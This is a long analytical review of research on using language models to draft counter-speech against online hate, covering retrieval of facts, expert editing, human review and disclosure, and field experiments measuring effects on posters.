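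The posts were public, and an ethics board approved the study. But people who post in a forum about a medical condition don't expect a moderation system to read those posts before rebuking them for a political comment. A reply that revealed knowledge of those posts might well come across as a threat. A charity's critics could also fairly describe the practice as keeping files on political opponents.

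The 2026 paper recommends telling users that AI is involved, having people review replies, limiting the use of profiles, and letting users opt out. It also warns that the same technique could be used for political manipulation.

Personalisation isn't possible for many commenters. The team started with 292 toxic comments and removed those by people who had posted fewer than 20 comments, which cut more than half and left 128. Personalisation would therefore exclude new and disposable accounts, which may be the ones people use for abuse.

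Using the thread intrudes on privacy far less than using the history, because everyone who reads the exchange can already see the thread. Since it isn't clear from the ratings that adding the history improves replies, a charity would do better to start with the thread alone.

### Drafting whole dialogues with experts

*CATCH-ME if you RAG* (Bonaldi, Martone and Guerini, 2026) presents a dataset of 2,015 invented dialogues in English, Italian, Maltese, Polish and Spanish, each four to eight messages long. In each dialogue, one speaker spreads hateful misinformation and the other answers with facts from a fact-checking article, sometimes together with material from NGO reports. Eleven fact-checkers and twelve NGO workers produced the dialogues over 18 months, mostly by editing drafts from a model.

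The dialogues are fictitious, which keeps real users' words out of the dataset but makes the dialogues less realistic. The hateful speaker is deliberately blunt and stereotyped, and the counter-speaker always has the last word, so the dialogues can't show whether a real opponent would have given up, changed the subject or attacked the person replying.

The experts worked in several ways, three of which allow a comparison:

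| Method | Edits per 100 words | Seconds per message | Repetition in drafts | Repetition in final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a whole dialogue drafted by GPT-4o mini | 31 | 96 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Choose and edit suggestions from Llama 3.1 8B, message by message | 42 | 165 | 10.3 | 7.9 |
| Write everything by hand | – | 236 | – | 2.5 |

An edit here means inserting, deleting, replacing or moving words. Researchers consider a text heavily edited above 40 edits per 100 words, so GPT-4o mini's drafts needed substantial but not drastic changes. The drafts cut the time per message by more than half. The edit count covers both speakers, though, and some of the edits will have gone into making the hateful messages more natural.

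The repetition score measures how often sequences of words recur in stretches of about 1,000 words. GPT-4o mini's drafts scored almost twice as high as the dialogues experts wrote by hand, and editing closed only about a fifth of that gap. People who start from a draft evidently keep much of its wording, even when told to avoid repetition. A stretch of 1,000 words usually spans several of these short dialogues, so the score combines repetition within a dialogue and repetition across dialogues.

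Bonaldi and colleagues suggest that a model repeats itself less when it can plan the whole dialogue than when it writes one message at a time. This may be true, but the comparison can't establish it because the two methods used different models. GPT-4o mini wrote the complete dialogues, and a fine-tuned version of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B wrote the single messages. A fair test would use the same model for both methods.

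Writing a complete dialogue is also easier than taking part in one. GPT-4o mini wrote both the hateful messages and the replies, so it could have the opponent raise objections that could be answered from the article.

Experts made 11 edits per 100 words in Spanish, 21 in Italian and about 50 or more in English, Maltese and Polish. Bonaldi and colleagues attribute the high figures for Polish and Maltese to weaker drafts in languages with less training data. That can't explain the English figure, for which they cite the work of removing repetition. A different team edited each language, and some teams may have been stricter than others.

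#### What the generation test measured

Bonaldi and colleagues also had a newer model, Qwen3 8B, write single replies to the hateful messages in 400 of the dialogues. Every prompt included any earlier messages. One version added nothing else, another added the passages the experts had used, and a third added passages that software had found. GPT-4.1 mini then scored the replies from 1 to 5.

| Prompt contains | Relevance to the previous message | Faithfulness to the experts' passages |
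|---|---|---|
| Dialogue only | 4.71 | 2.70 |
| Dialogue and the experts' passages | 4.54 | 4.12 |
| Dialogue and passages found by software | 4.51 | 3.14 |

Given only the dialogue, Qwen3 stayed on topic very well. It wasn't given the passages, so its low faithfulness score doesn't mean its statements were false. Adding documents made the replies slightly less relevant, perhaps because a model that has to use a passage sometimes works it in where it doesn't quite fit.

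Every version of the prompt included the dialogue, so the test doesn't measure the benefit of the dialogue itself. The search for passages provides better evidence. The best search model put a correct passage among its top ten results 46% of the time when the query was only the latest hateful message, and 60% of the time when it was the whole dialogue. Later messages in an argument, such as "And who let that happen?", often depend on earlier ones for their meaning.

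### How quality changes over a longer exchange

None of these experiments had people rate a model's counter-speech at every turn of a conversation. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of conversation.

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025), people rated the replies at each point in role-play conversations. Ratings of the human-written replies rose slightly as the conversations went on, while ratings of the generated ones fell. The generated replies' overall quality declined gradually, with a coefficient of −0.029 per turn, which is about 0.3 points over ten turns if the coefficient is in points on the rating scale. An experiment that tested only the opening replies would have missed this decline. On average, the two kinds of reply did not differ significantly on five of the six qualities, including overall quality, and the models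 did better on the sixth, their use of knowledge.

One possible cause is that models keep using the same approach. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (2026) examines 322 emotional-support conversations with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2 70B, and compares them with 50 conversations between people. Its measure, called stickiness, is the probability that a tactic $T$ used in one turn appears again in the next:

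$$P(T \in \text{turn}_t \mid T \in \text{turn}_{t-1})$$

If a supporter expresses sympathy in ten turns, and six of those are followed by another turn expressing sympathy, the stickiness of sympathy is 0.6. The models reused their tactics more than people did. Measures of repeated wording and BERTScore did not detect this difference, because a model can express the same sympathy in different words each time.

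The same thing could easily happen in counter-speech. A chat model might answer three hateful messages with three differently worded calls for empathy. These replies would score as varied on measures that count repeated phrases, including the repetition score in the CATCH-ME study, but the person receiving them would probably notice the repetition by the second reply.

#### Opponents played by a model

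Testing long arguments on real people is slow, so some researchers have a second model play the opponent. In *Adversarial Generation of Multi-Turn Debates for Hate Speech Mitigation*, Bayat, Gensale and Cagliero (2026) had two models debate sensitive topics for eight rounds. One defended a prejudiced position and the other argued against it, each writing two or three sentences at a time. A third model scored the counter-speech in each round from 0 to 10 for directness, evidence and persuasiveness. Bayat and colleagues kept the rounds in which the counter-speech averaged at least 6 and used them as source material for later replies.

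Having two models argue in set rounds is a practical way to collect arguments, but a weak test of dialogue. Each round had a set purpose, such as giving examples or appealing to emotion, which forced more variety than a free conversation might have. Both models also had to hold their positions to the end, so even a good argument could not change the other's position.

Conversations between models can also become repetitive for reasons that have little to do with either side's arguments. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), many conversations became repetitive after some steps, and both models then went on producing similar text. The models had no instructions and were limited to 50 tokens per message, so a structured debate might avoid this. But if a simulated opponent starts repeating itself, the counter-speech will look repetitive for reasons that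 wouldn't apply to a human opponent.

It would be better to base simulated opponents on records of real exchanges. *Echoes of Discord* (2025), which forecasts how people react when their hate speech is challenged, reports that few earlier studies had modelled those reactions. Most work on the effects of counter-speech had looked at bystanders.

### Dialogues with people who hold the belief

For *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 American adults who believed at least one such theory, for example that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. The participants described the belief and their reasons in their own words. Some then discussed it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was told to debunk it. Others talked to the same model about working from home, and others only read a statement that their belief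 was a dangerous conspiracy theory. The researchers measured what participants believed afterwards.

After the debunking dialogue, belief was 13.1 points lower on a 100-point scale than after the unrelated conversation, a drop of 16%. It was 9.3 points lower than after the warning. The second comparison matters for counter-speech because the dialogue gave participants arguments, while the warning resembles a reply that denounces a post without answering it.

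Participants as a whole did not come to see Jews more favourably. But among the 266 who had started with an unfavourable view, favourability rose by 7.3 points (25%) compared with the unrelated conversation.

About a month later, 896 of the participants answered the questions again. Rabb and colleagues estimate that roughly half of the effect on belief remained, and a simple comparison of the groups was still significant. For attitudes among those who had been unfavourable, the estimate was similar, but the simple comparison was no longer significant.

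The participants' reasons show why a model might need to see what the other person has said. Of the claims made in support of the "Great Replacement" theory, 60% were each made by only one participant, so a reply written in advance would have missed most of them. Still, the experiment doesn't prove that the back-and-forth was essential, because no group read a well-argued text that ignored their particular reasons.

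It is also quite different from an argument on social media, because the participants had agreed to take part in a survey and talked to the model in private. The dialogue was somewhat less effective for participants with the most antisemitic views. The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, supported the research and announced it in *Experimental AI Chatbots Significantly Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (2025). Rabb and colleagues see engagement as a central challenge, since a chatbot can only correct people who are willing to talk to it. Somebody who has just posted abuse in a public thread may not be willing to do so.

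## Are the replies accurate, and how much must people correct?

The dialogues that weakened antisemitic beliefs relied on factual arguments, and chat models can get facts wrong. Giving a model documents to work from makes its replies more specific, and readers prefer these replies. It is less clear how often the replies are true, because researchers have mostly measured whether they agree with the documents or counted people's edits. In the most detailed editing study, experts changed 60% of the drafts.

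### Why replies from memory are vague or false

A model without documents to consult relies on what it learned in training. Suppose it has begun a reply about migrant doctors with "The share of NHS doctors who trained abroad is about". Unless the right number was common in the training data, the model may spread its probability over several numbers, and if the software picks a wrong one, the sentence sounds just as certain.

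General statements such as "Migrants make a valuable contribution" are safer because they are hard to prove wrong. Chat models are also likely to produce them because they fit many contexts.

Asking a model for facts without supplying any can produce vague and inaccurate replies. *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation* (Martone, Bonaldi and Guerini) describes an earlier experiment that used a "fact-based" prompt against conspiracy theories. The replies were generic and often contained made-up information.

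Training a model to persuade may make its replies less accurate. *The Role of AI in Counterspeech* (Obermaier, Buerger and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Bavarian research institute bidt, summarises three experiments in which more than 79,000 people discussed politics with chat models. Overall, 81% of what the models wrote was accurate, but about one in three checkable claims from the most persuasive model was false. Replies were more persuasive when they contained more information, which also gave the models more chances to be wrong.

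A factual error is especially damaging in counter-speech because the reply usually accuses someone else of being wrong. The author of the post can look up the claim, publish a correction and seem the more honest one to the bystanders the reply was meant to reach. People can then more easily dismiss the charity's other replies.

Denying something true has the same effect. One post in the study by Martone and colleagues objects to letting people into the country without checks and adds that "even Obama said it". The quote is genuine, so the post's author could easily have refuted a reply that called it fake.

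### Looking up the facts first

Retrieval means finding relevant documents and adding them to the prompt. For the post about Obama, it could work like this:

1. **Search.** The software has already split a collection of documents into short passages, and it now compares the post with each of them. A word search gives most weight to rare shared words, such as "Obama". A search by meaning turns the post and the passage into lists of numbers, $u$ and $v$, and computes the cosine of the angle between them, which is highest when the two point in the same direction:

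$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

2. **Select.** The software keeps the few passages with the highest scores. One confirms the quote and dates it to a news conference in 2005. Another adds that, in a longer clip, Obama also said that securing the borders would not be enough.
3. **Prompt.** The software places these passages in the prompt with the post and an instruction to use nothing else.
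4. **Write.** The model's draft accepts that Obama expressed concerns and adds that he did not see border security as a complete solution. A second sentence praises immigrants' contributions to society.
5. **Check.** A fact-checker compares the draft with the passages, adds the date and deletes the second sentence, which breaks the rule against partisan or emotive language.

The passages, the draft and the edits come from Martone and colleagues. They started from the fact-checking articles and wrote posts to fit them, so their study doesn't show whether software would have found the right article. For the NGO reports, software suggested matches and two of the researchers checked them by hand.

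### Retrieval from official documents

Damo, Cabrio and Villata, in the 2026 version of *Beating Hateful Narratives on Social Media with Facts*, tested the whole process. They collected 32,792 documents from the United Nations, the EU's legal database and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, and split them into about 3.2 million passages. For each of the 5,003 posts in MultiCONAN, the software selected three passages. A model summarised them and then wrote a reply of at most two sentences.

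Damo and colleagues tested four models with three methods of searching for documents, and compared the replies with those the same models wrote without documents. With the best search method, JudgeLM chose the replies based on documents in 62% to 84% of comparisons, depending on the model. This was predictable, because JudgeLM's instructions included assessing factuality and the number of relevant facts.

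The human ratings are more useful. Twenty-six volunteers each read ten posts with nine replies per post, one from MultiCONAN and two from each model. In each cell below, the first number is for replies without retrieval and the second is for replies with it.

| Model | Factuality (1 to 3) | Judged effective | Times chosen as best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.14 / 2.50 | 66% / 76% | 33 / 67 |
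| GPT-4o mini | 1.89 / 2.41 | 57% / 73% | 14 / 71 |
| Command R7B | 1.85 / 2.25 | 46% / 66% | 7 / 26 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.77 / 2.16 | 42% / 60% | 11 / 24 |

Retrieval helped every model, and readers rated a document-based reply best in 188 of 260 cases. The MultiCONAN replies did worst, with 18% judged effective.

Length may explain part of the preference. In a smaller test on 80 posts, GPT-4o mini's replies averaged 35 tokens without documents. The paper gives two conflicting averages for replies written with three passages, 54 and 89 tokens.

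The factuality ratings also don't establish that the replies were true, because readers who don't look a statement up can judge only whether it sounds factual. Damo and colleagues therefore had another model estimate whether the retrieved passages supported each reply. For GPT-4o mini with the best search method, the average probability was 0.31 for support, 0.04 for contradiction and 0.65 for neither. An invented statistic on a subject that the passages don't mention would fall under "neither". Damo and colleagues acknowledge that this test measures consistency with the passages and doesn't directly measure made-up facts.

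They also compared readers who belonged to at least one of the groups attacked in the test posts with readers who belonged to none. Without retrieval, members of attacked groups judged 43% of replies effective, and the other readers 53%. With retrieval, the figures were 68% and 71%. So the people such replies are meant to defend rated them lower, though the gap was smaller when the replies contained evidence. The comparison is rough, because a woman counted as a member of an attacked group even when she was rating a reply about Muslims. Thirteen of the 26 readers were women, and only two were Muslim.

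The choice of sources also affects how good the replies are for each targeted group. The UN collection has 8,040 documents filed under women but only 406 under Muslims, 178 under Jews and 164 under LGBT+ people. Official documents are easy to trace, but they read like resolutions, and a model may carry some of that language into its replies.

### Searching only when facts would help

Statistics can't rebut a comment that compares people to vermin. *Counter with Evidence!* (Nath, Kumar and Chakraborty, 2026) presents a system called FIRE that accounts for this by using two small models. The first sorts the post into one of five types, using similar labelled posts as a guide. It also writes a web search query for misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, but not for dehumanising language or expressions of opinion or disgust. The second model then writes a reply suited to the type.

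Nath and colleagues compared FIRE with 28 other set-ups, including larger models with and without fine-tuning. FIRE scored 0.969 for factuality, and the best alternative, a fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B, scored 0.810. The paper's text reports a 12.2% improvement, but 0.969 is about 20% higher than 0.810. Without web search, FIRE scored 0.832, so most of its lead came from the search.

"Factuality" here means that a classifier found support for the reply in a fixed set of evidence. The models without retrieval never saw any evidence, so they could lose points for a true statement that the evidence didn't cover. The retrieval-based alternatives scored up to 0.715. They received the evidence attached to a similar post, which might not fit the new one. Four of the six fine-tuned models have the same score for factuality as for category accuracy, to three decimal places, which looks like a copying mistake.

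Category accuracy measures how often a system both identifies the type of hate and uses a suitable strategy. FIRE did both for 70% of posts, compared with 63% for the best alternative. When the first model picks the wrong type, the system may skip a necessary search.

Thirty annotators preferred FIRE's replies to those of a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B in 86% to 93% of cases, depending on the quality they were judging. In the printed example, a post claims that no Muslims are compatible with Western society. Llama's reply says that Muslims are diverse and that integration varies. FIRE's reply cites Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, which is enough to refute a claim about all Muslims, but two vague sentences about diversity and mutual growth follow.

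### What experts changed

Martone and colleagues, in their study from May 2026, asked how much work is left for people when the model already has the right documents. They wrote 108 posts that each combined a false or misleading claim with a stereotype about one of six groups. GPT-4o mini answered every post three times, in two sentences and without example replies:

- **As a fact-checker**, it received a fact-checking article and guidelines based on a European code of standards, which call for verifiable facts and precise, unemotional language.
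- **As an NGO worker**, it received reports that rebut common myths, and guidelines that call for kindness, support for the people under attack and empathy with the fears behind the post.
- **In the mixed strategy**, it received both kinds of document and a combined set of guidelines.

Eleven fact-checkers and twelve NGO workers from seven organisations in four countries then edited the 324 replies. Each group worked on its own strategy and on part of the mixed set, and only one expert edited each reply.

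| Strategy | Editors | Replies | Changed | Edits per 100 words, all replies | Edits per 100 words, changed replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checker | Fact-checkers | 108 | 45% | 22 | 47 |
| NGO | NGO workers | 108 | 73% | 26 | 36 |
| Mixed | Fact-checkers | 32 | 44% | 13 | 29 |
| Mixed | NGO workers | 76 | 68% | 24 | 35 |

The experts left 40% of all drafts unchanged. Fact-checkers approved more than half of the mixed drafts without edits, while NGO workers approved less than a third. Fact-checkers changed fewer of the drafts written in their own strategy, but they nearly rewrote the ones they did change.

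The 40% figure is not an accuracy rate, because the experts changed tone, added context and removed repetition as well as checking facts. Martone and colleagues don't report how many drafts contained a false statement, which is what a charity would most want to know. It would be worth counting these drafts with a current model, since GPT-4o mini dates from 2024.

Many of the edits removed clichés, such as "the claim is false", which the model repeated when writing as a fact-checker, and "important to recognise", which it repeated when writing as an NGO worker. Editing also made the replies slightly easier to read. Reading ease scores rose from between 13 and 25 to between 22 and 29, which is still very difficult text for social media.

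The work took 44 hours, or about eight minutes per reply, which is as long as the NGO staff behind CONAN needed to write a reply from scratch in 2019. However, these experts also had to read the documents and mark the passages that supported each statement. In CATCH-ME, a related project on dialogues, editing drafts took less than half as long as writing by hand. Still, a draft saves little time if somebody has to check it properly. Preparing the guidelines, documents and posts took another five person-months.

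Six volunteers compared model drafts with their edited versions to test whether the editing was worthwhile, using only heavily edited replies. They preferred the edited version in 68 of 99 judgments for following the guidelines and in 64 for precise and complete information, and preferred the model's draft in the rest, about a third of the time.

#### Facts, kindness or both

Crowd workers then rated the edited replies from a bystander's point of view, on a five-step scale from "no attempt made" to "very good". These are the averages:

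| Strategy | Challenges the facts | Challenges the stereotype | Promotes empathy | Discourages agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checker | 3.37 | 2.57 | 1.96 | 2.88 |
| NGO | 2.43 | 2.94 | 2.96 | 2.71 |
| Mixed | 3.46 | 3.22 | 2.91 | 3.13 |

The mixed strategy roughly matched each specialist in its own area. According to the paper's conclusion, it also discouraged agreement significantly more than the fact-checker strategy did, but the reported test found a significant difference only from the NGO strategy. Raters agreed little with each other, with a kappa of 0.25. Because everyone rated edited replies, the scores don't show how well the raw drafts would have done.

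In an earlier pilot, some of the five volunteers assumed that a factual claim was true when a reply in the NGO style did not dispute it. A warm reply that ignores a false statistic may therefore help to spread it. This is a good reason to use the mixed strategy, which combines facts and empathy, though fitting both into two sentences produced the least readable drafts.

### What help do counter-speakers want?

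*Empowering NGOs in Countering Online Hate Messages* (2021) proposed a tool that would suggest replies to NGO staff as they worked. In *Counterspeakers' Perspectives* (2024), Mun, Buerger and colleagues asked what people would use such tools for. They interviewed ten activists with two to ten years' experience of answering hate and surveyed 342 social media users, nearly all American.

The survey asked people why they had seen hate speech and not responded. Most (73%) didn't think responding would make any difference, while 31% feared anger or threats, 22% didn't know what to say, and 21% didn't have time. A drafting tool helps with the last two reasons, but not with the doubt that replying works.

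Facts were the most popular form of help. Of the people surveyed, 66% liked the idea of a bot that supplies relevant facts, and 58% thought a tool that suggests facts would be useful. But facts are also what a model without access to sources is most likely to get wrong.

Survey participants and activists differed on how much of the work software should do. Some survey participants were happy for it to find the hate, answer it and deal with the abuse that came back. The activists were interested in help finding posts but wanted to control everything after that. Several saw replying as a moral act that would lose its point if a machine did it. One activist, from Cameroon, doubted that models trained on Western data would understand hate speech there.

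#### Writing with the model

A tool can also help people write their own replies. Ding, Ping and colleagues, in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration to Support Learning in Counterspeech Writing*, built CounterQuill, which starts with a short lesson on hate speech. Users then mark whom a post attacks and how, and answer questions about the stereotype and the harm it does. Their answers become the first draft, and they can select individual sentences for the model to rewrite.

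Twenty people tried the system and discussed it in interviews afterwards. Fourteen felt the reply was their own, which they attributed to keeping their original wording and changing only parts of it. Sixteen liked being able to pick the sentences to rewrite. But the study didn't compare the system with an ordinary chatbot, and the interviews can't show whether the replies were any good. Users spent 41 minutes on average with the system, so it suits training better than answering many posts.

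Every participant used the option to make the text more empathetic. One was pleased that it had added "This is an opportunity for us to work together." The experts in the study by Martone and colleagues spent much of their time deleting such phrases. Beginners may not recognise a model's clichés, which is a reason to have experienced people review beginners' replies.

*Can NLP Tackle Hate Speech in the Real World?* (2025) addressed the question through paid focus groups with NGOs on online gender-based violence. People who do this work can become targets themselves, and the paper leaves out all details that could identify the participants.

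### Automatic posting or drafts only?

The best argument for full automation is scale. Replying once to every account that Twitter counted as spreading hate in the second half of 2020 would take about 147,000 hours at eight minutes per reply, or 160 people working full-time for six months. At the 96 seconds per message that editors needed in CATCH-ME, it would take about 32 people. A large platform could afford 160 people, but most charities could not afford even 32.

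Automation would also spare people from reading hateful posts and from the abuse that follows a reply. A drafting tool protects them much less, because the reviewer still has to read each post. If it lets staff answer twice as many posts, they will also read twice as many. Mun and colleagues raise this risk and suggest features that slow users down.

One reason to have models only draft replies is that they make errors. If a hypothetical 2% of automatic replies contained a false statement, replying once to each of those 1.1 million accounts would publish 22,000 such replies. Another reason is responsibility, and one survey participant liked the idea of having someone to "blame" if a reply went wrong. When a person approves each reply, it is at least clear who should correct a mistake, provided that they actually read the reply. Obermaier and colleagues warn that people often accept a model's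 suggestions without thinking, even when they know that it makes mistakes.

The bidt report, which grew out of a workshop with researchers and practitioners, favours using AI to draft replies and support human judgement. It suggests that models could help with logical arguments, calming replies and pointing out contradictions, while people express empathy and solidarity. This is expert opinion, not an experimental result. The editing study does not clearly support this division. NGO workers changed far more of the empathetic drafts than fact-checkers did of the factual ones, but the NGO workers changed the mixed drafts almost as often, so the difference may come from the editors rather than the type of draft.

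For a charity, drafting is the better choice for now, because nobody has measured how many false statements would get through without a reviewer. Limited automation might be reasonable sooner. Staff could approve a set of sourced facts, and the software could post only those in reply to recurring claims.

### Should the reply disclose the machine's part?

Mun and colleagues think any bot that posts counter-speech should clearly state that it isn't human. In 2025, undisclosed AI replies on ChangeMyView caused an outcry over consent and research ethics, as Ding and colleagues recount. Several activists worried about losing the trust they had built, and one said an automated reply "loses all credibility" once people find out. The discovery would be worse if the model had also invented an identity, such as by claiming to be Muslim.

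Disclosing AI use could weaken a reply meant mainly to comfort someone, though. The bidt report cites research in which people found AI-generated and AI-assisted messages less empathetic than purely human ones. Disclosure should matter less for a factual correction, especially one with a link that readers can check. Readers may also distrust replies without a label. In another study cited in the report, people familiar with Twitter were more likely to suspect an account of being a bot when they disagreed with it.

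It is harder to decide whether to label replies that a person and a model wrote together. Obermaier and colleagues leave open how much help from a model should require a label, and Mun and colleagues call for more research. Few people would expect a label if the model only corrected the grammar. At the other extreme, a volunteer who approves drafts without reading them is effectively posting a bot's replies under a human name.

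For cases in between, it makes sense to ask what the reader would take the reply to mean. A correction about a 2005 news conference mainly needs to be true, and a named person or organisation can vouch for that whoever wrote the sentence. But someone under attack will also take a message of support to mean that somebody cared enough to write. If nobody did, leaving out the label misleads the person the message was meant to help.

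## Do generated replies reduce hate when they are posted?

In the main experiment that posted a chat model's replies and tracked the recipients, the replies did not measurably reduce hate. People who got a generated appeal to empathy were less likely to delete their post than people who got no reply. Short messages written by researchers have sometimes done better, though their effects are small and vary between experiments. Chat models can change the minds of people who agree to talk to them, so generated replies may fail partly because they are posted in public to strangers who did not ask for them.

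### What messages written by people achieve

The best evidence comes from field experiments, in which researchers find people who have just posted hate, choose at random who gets a reply, and compare what those who got one do next with what the others do. Without the random choice, a difference in behavior might only mean that milder users attract more replies.

*Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech in a social media field experiment* (Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues, 2021) tested three kinds of reply on 1,350 Twitter users who had posted racist or xenophobic tweets. Empathy messages were similar to "For African Americans, it really hurts to see people use language like this." Warnings reminded users that friends and family could see the tweet. Humorous replies were pictures of animals with captions asking the user to stop tweeting. Six accounts run by people posted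 the replies between November 2020 and January 2021.

Users who got an empathetic reply to a xenophobic tweet were 8.4 percentage points more likely to delete it than users who got no reply. They also posted 1.3 fewer xenophobic tweets over the next four weeks, a drop of around one-third according to the Immigration Policy Lab's *Empathy Helps Counter Hate Speech*. Replies that used warnings or humour had no consistent effect.

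The "one-third" figure is uncertain. After correction for the number of outcomes tested, the p-value was 0.053 for deletion and 0.112 for later xenophobic tweets. Users in the empathy group also posted about 92 fewer tweets of any kind, and the xenophobic share of their tweets did not fall significantly, so some may have just stopped tweeting for a while. However, a joint test across four of the outcomes does support an effect of empathy (p = 0.017).

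Many of the same researchers ran a larger experiment the following winter. *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups* (Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues, 2025) reports on 2,102 users, mostly in the United States. The researchers designed the messages themselves, rather than generating them with a language model, and posted them from accounts run by people. They used one classifier to rank tweets before checking them by hand, and another to help count the users' later xenophobic tweets.

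One type of message asked users to imagine being a member of the group and reading the tweet. A second asked them to remember the last time somebody had attacked them on Twitter. A third said that a friend or colleague from the group had received such tweets and found them hurtful, though the accounts were invented, so this person presumably was too. The fourth only expressed disapproval of the language. The last column below combines the first three types, which asked for or offered another perspective.

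| Outcome | No reply | Disapproval | Perspective messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted the tweet | 5.1% | 6.6% | 8.7% |
| Xenophobic share of later tweets | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Likes on the original tweet | 1.98 | 1.50 | 0.91 |
| Retweets of the original tweet | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

Only the effect of the perspective messages on deletion remained significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.012). One extra person deleted their tweet for every 28 who got a message. The differences in later xenophobic tweets could easily be due to chance.

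The users sent 418 replies to the researchers' accounts. Of these, 13 were apologetic, 180 repeated the hate or attacked the account, and the rest were neutral. A volunteer reading those replies would probably conclude that the messages had failed, even though they had raised the deletion rate.

### Llama 3 against fixed messages

Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, ran the closest thing to a field test of zero-shot counter-speech. In June and July 2024 they searched X (formerly Twitter) for posts containing terms from a list, checked by hand that the posts were hateful, and randomly assigned the users who posted them to five groups. One group got no reply. Each user in the other four got one public reply, which either appealed to empathy or warned of consequences. The reply was either one of five fixed messages or written for that post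 by Llama 3 70B Chat. The analysis covers 2,664 users.

The researchers gave the model no example replies. They told the model it was a social media user committed to countering hate speech, defined the strategy, and asked for 30 to 40 words in two or three short sentences. They also told it to work out why the post was harmful before replying. They checked that each reply had a suitable tone and posted it from accounts that looked ordinary. They told users about the experiment only afterwards.

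They then measured whether users deleted the post, how many hateful posts they made in the next two weeks, and how much the average toxicity of their posts changed. Here are the averages:

| Reply | Deleted the post | Later hateful posts | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.13% | 9.07 | +3.44% |
| Fixed, empathy | 3.94% | 9.20 | +2.99% |
| Fixed, warning | 7.72% | 8.04 | +1.88% |
| Generated, empathy | 3.74% | 8.18 | +9.74% |
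| Generated, warning | 5.21% | 9.16 | +4.54% |

Random groups still differ a little by luck, so Bär and colleagues estimated the effects with a regression:

$$y_i = \alpha + \theta t_i + \beta^{T} x_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the outcome for user $i$, and $t_i$ is 1 if the user got the reply and 0 if not. The variable $x_i$ lists the user's characteristics from before the experiment, such as follower count and earlier hateful posts. The goal is to estimate $\theta$, the effect of the reply. In the comparison of generated and fixed messages, $t_i$ is 1 for generated messages and 0 for fixed ones.

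They plot the confidence intervals without printing the numbers, but an estimate and its p-value are enough to calculate an approximate interval. The effect of fixed warnings on later hateful posts was −1.03 with a p-value of 0.022, which puts it about 2.3 standard errors from zero. Its standard error was therefore about 0.45, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. The table applies the same calculation to the main results.

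| Comparison | Outcome | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed empathy against no reply | Deletion, percentage points | −2.62 | −5.3 to +0.1 |
| Generated empathy against no reply | Deletion, percentage points | −2.89 | −5.6 to −0.2 |
| Fixed warning against no reply | Later hateful posts | −1.03 | −1.9 to −0.1 |
| Generated against fixed warning | Later hateful posts | +0.84 | +0.1 to +1.6 |
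| Generated against fixed empathy | Toxicity, percentage points | +2.80 | 0.0 to +5.6 |

Fixed warnings cut later hateful posts by about 11%. Neither kind of generated reply significantly improved any outcome, and the generated appeals to empathy made deletion less likely. No type of reply significantly changed toxicity compared with not replying.

The evidence that generated replies do harm is weak. Comparing four kinds of reply with the control group on three outcomes gives 12 comparisons, and comparing generated with fixed messages adds six. Four of the 18 were significant at the 5% level, and about one would be expected by chance. None of the four, including the benefit of fixed warnings, would remain significant after the correction that Gennaro and colleagues applied to their results.

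The toxicity result also depends heavily on the adjustment for earlier behaviour. The adjustment reduced the gap between generated and fixed empathy from 6.75 percentage points to 2.80, so much of the raw gap probably came from who happened to be in each group. On later hateful posts, the raw average for generated empathy was nearly as low as for fixed warnings. The experiment makes a large benefit from a single generated reply unlikely, but it can't rule out a small one.

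After a generated appeal to empathy, subscribers to Twitter's paid tier posted significantly more hate than non-subscribers who got the same treatment (p = 0.012). This is a problem for efforts to limit the spread of hate, because the platform's algorithm boosts subscribers' posts. When Bär and colleagues accounted for the difference between subscribers and other users, the gap in later hateful posts between users who got generated warnings and those who got fixed ones was no longer significant (p = 0.107).

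Bär and colleagues released the study as a preprint in November 2024. It remains the main evidence on how a model's replies affect the people who receive them.

### Was it the model, the fit or the wording?

Even if the generated replies really did do worse, the experiment can't show why, because the model wrote every fitted reply and people wrote every fixed one. Users may have disliked machine-written text, or being told what was wrong with their own post. Separating these explanations would require fitted replies written by people and fixed replies written by a model.

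Bär and colleagues suspect that some users recognised the generated text and felt deceived, but they didn't ask the users. The fixed messages, one of which calls compassion "our most powerful tool for change", hardly sound more spontaneous than the generated ones.

The warnings were also worded differently. The fixed ones mostly concern the reader's own future, including jobs, family and the permanence of online posts. The prompt for the generated ones also asked for an explanation of why the post was harmful, so the printed examples tend to start with a rebuke. The reply to a two-word insult to Islam began with the point that such hate speech could lead to violence against Muslims, then added that it could damage the author's reputation, and ended with the importance of respecting all religions. A reader annoyed by the point about violence may not care about the one about reputation.

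The replies tailored to each post did not always suit it. When one post called the investor Bill Ackman a parasite, the model gave its author a hard-to-take-seriously warning of "potential legal repercussions". Raters in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* thought extra context could make a reply more persuasive, but they were guessing how other people would react. The model in Bär and colleagues' experiment was also given only the post, not the thread or the author's history.

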